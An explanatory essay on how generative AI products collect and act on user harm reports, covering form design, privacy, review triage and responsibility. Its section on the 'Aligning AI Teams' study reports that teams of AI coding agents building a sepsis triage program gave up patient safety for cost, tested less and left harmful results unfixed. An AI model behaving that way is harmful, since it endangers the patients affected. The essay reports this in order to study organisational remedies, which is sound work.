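Many AI products make harm difficult to report. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products and found that eight had no way to give feedback on their AI features. The others almost always asked for negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback much less often. Their lists of reasons for negative feedback always included poor quality, but only some included harm, bias or offensive content. The paper's screenshots date from March 2025, so some products may have improved since.

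Frik and colleagues also had 13 eBay users try a prototype form. Those who had to report an irrelevant answer went straight to the thumbs-down. Some of those who had to report a more serious problem ignored the thumbs-down and searched the menus for a way to report it, because they thought the thumbs were only for voting.

To report a dangerous answer in ChatGPT, users press thumbs-down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", according to OpenAI. Users who think the thumbs-down is only a vote may never see the last option. A separate "Report a problem" link, which Frik and colleagues recommend, would help. Google already requires AI apps in its Play store to let users report offensive content without leaving the app.

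The form should also separate "harmful" from "I disagree", because only reports of harm need urgent review. The developer should still keep the disagreements. On X, comments about whether a note was needed were partly opinion, but notes revised using them still tended to improve.

More categories don't always make reports clearer. The eBay users mostly took "unsafe" to mean physical danger and overlooked harassment. They also doubted they could recognise copyright or privacy breaches. Frik and colleagues therefore recommend fewer, broader options, such as "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful".

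Asking for a reason helps whoever has to act on the report. On X, Grok was more than twice as likely to reject vague suggestions as highly specific ones. *WeAudit* (2025) gives people who test image generators a more detailed form, where they can highlight the images that illustrate the harm and say whether it affects their own identity or a community they know. This suits volunteer auditors, but a user in a hurry might give up. An optional text box loses fewer reports, but more of them show only that something was wrong.

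For chatbot users, the main risk of reporting a fault is losing privacy. A report about advice on suicide or debt may expose the whole conversation. Frik and colleagues tested a switch that withheld the user's identity, and most participants didn't much care about it. A few doubted that it worked, and some wanted the company to be able to contact them. But the participants were discussing shopping features, and people might feel differently about a medical conversation.

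OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* says users can report a shared ChatGPT conversation without signing in. Anonymous reports are easier to fake in bulk, and the company can't ask the reporter follow-up questions. One compromise would be to hide the reporter's name from reviewers but keep a way to reply.

### From a report to a review

In the example, 100 of the 120 daily reports are wrong, so automatic penalties would mostly fall on harmless answers. Waiting for a second report works on a forum, but it rarely helps when each answer has only one reader. A credible report should therefore lead to a review, and the reviewer should decide whether to correct anything.

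If each report takes five minutes to review, 120 reports a day take 10 hours. A service with a billion daily answers and the same reporting rates would need 10,000 hours of review a day. Software can group similar reports and discard obvious spam, but reviewers will still have to choose what to read first.

Reviewers should weigh the severity of the possible harm as well as the chance that the report is right. Suppose one report has a 10% chance of being right about a fatal drug dose, and another has a 60% chance of being right about an insult. If the dose counts as 100 units of harm and the insult as 1, the expected harm is 10 for the first and 0.6 for the second, so the reviewer should open the drug report first. For the gravest cases, such as working instructions for a weapon, the developer could block similar answers for a few hours while someone checks the report.

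People will disagree about the weights, and users can exaggerate to get their reports reviewed sooner, so reviewers can't rely on the category a user picks. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, its reviewers sometimes find that reported content breaks a different rule from the one the user selected, or no rule at all.

According to *Transparency & content moderation*, OpenAI may also act against people who submit "manifestly unfounded notices". This deters spam, but if applied too broadly, it would also deter honest users who are unsure, and five out of six reporters in the example were wrong.

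Reviewers make mistakes too, so a second reviewer should recheck a sample of their decisions. Suppose that each day they dismiss the 100 wrong reports and, by mistake, 4 of the 20 correct ones. A second reviewer who checked 20 of those 104 dismissed reports every day would find about 23 mistakes in a month. Unlike Slashdot's metamoderators, the second reviewer shouldn't know the first decision. For faults that are hard to see, the second check needs more time or expertise.

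### Who has to act

A fault report achieves nothing if everyone who sees it leaves it for someone else to act on. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in teams of AI agents (AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks). They asked five Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each model worked either alone or as a team of nine copies, with one manager and eight coders.

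The program was supposed to catch 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because treating only the 27 test patients needed to meet the first goal would bring the average to $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

Teams gave up more safety than models working alone. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for those the model wrote alone. The gap varied widely by model and task. It was about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On the task of building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

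The sepsis teams tested the finished program less often than lone agents did, found fewer harmful results and were less likely to fix those they found. Across all five models, a lone agent's programs scored 24 points higher on safety than a team's, but only 4 points higher once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours. The behaviours therefore seem to explain most of the gap, but the AI model that labelled them had access to each program's results, which could have influenced its labels. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

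Peer review and a group chat did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder in the sepsis task that it was personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

Srinivasan and colleagues compare this with classic research on bystanders, who may fail to help in an emergency when others are present. The experiment is only loosely comparable to people using chatbots. The manager had given each coder one part of the program, so a coder that ignored a fault elsewhere was partly following instructions, whereas users aren't assigned part of a chatbot to look after. The company's own staff, who do have separate jobs, are a closer parallel, but the experiment included no people and no models from other developers.

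Human organisations such as hospitals can also record harms without acting on them. The inspector general's *Adverse Events* page reports that hospitals investigated few of the harms they had recorded, and that even fewer led to improvements. This is evidence that collecting reports isn't enough, but it doesn't establish that naming a responsible person would have fixed the problem.

OpenAI lists warnings, account bans and limits on sharing among the enforcement measures that can follow a report. These can stop a user who misuses ChatGPT, but they don't correct a model that gives dangerous advice. OpenAI says its Model Quality team may also review reported content and apply filters. The company promises to tell people "as appropriate" whether their report led to enforcement. Most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined gave no indication of what would happen to feedback.

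Responsibility is clearer for child sexual exploitation, because a specialist organisation outside the company receives the reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, but not how many began with a user's complaint. European law is also giving the company more responsibility. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026, which gave OpenAI four months to meet extra duties, including assessing and reducing systemic risks.

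A company's named safety lead can become a bottleneck, or back down when a correction would delay a launch. The lead therefore needs the authority to change the product, as the lead coder had in the experiment, and a deadline for answering serious reports. Publishing how many reports missed the deadline would let outsiders notice if the lead lacked that authority.
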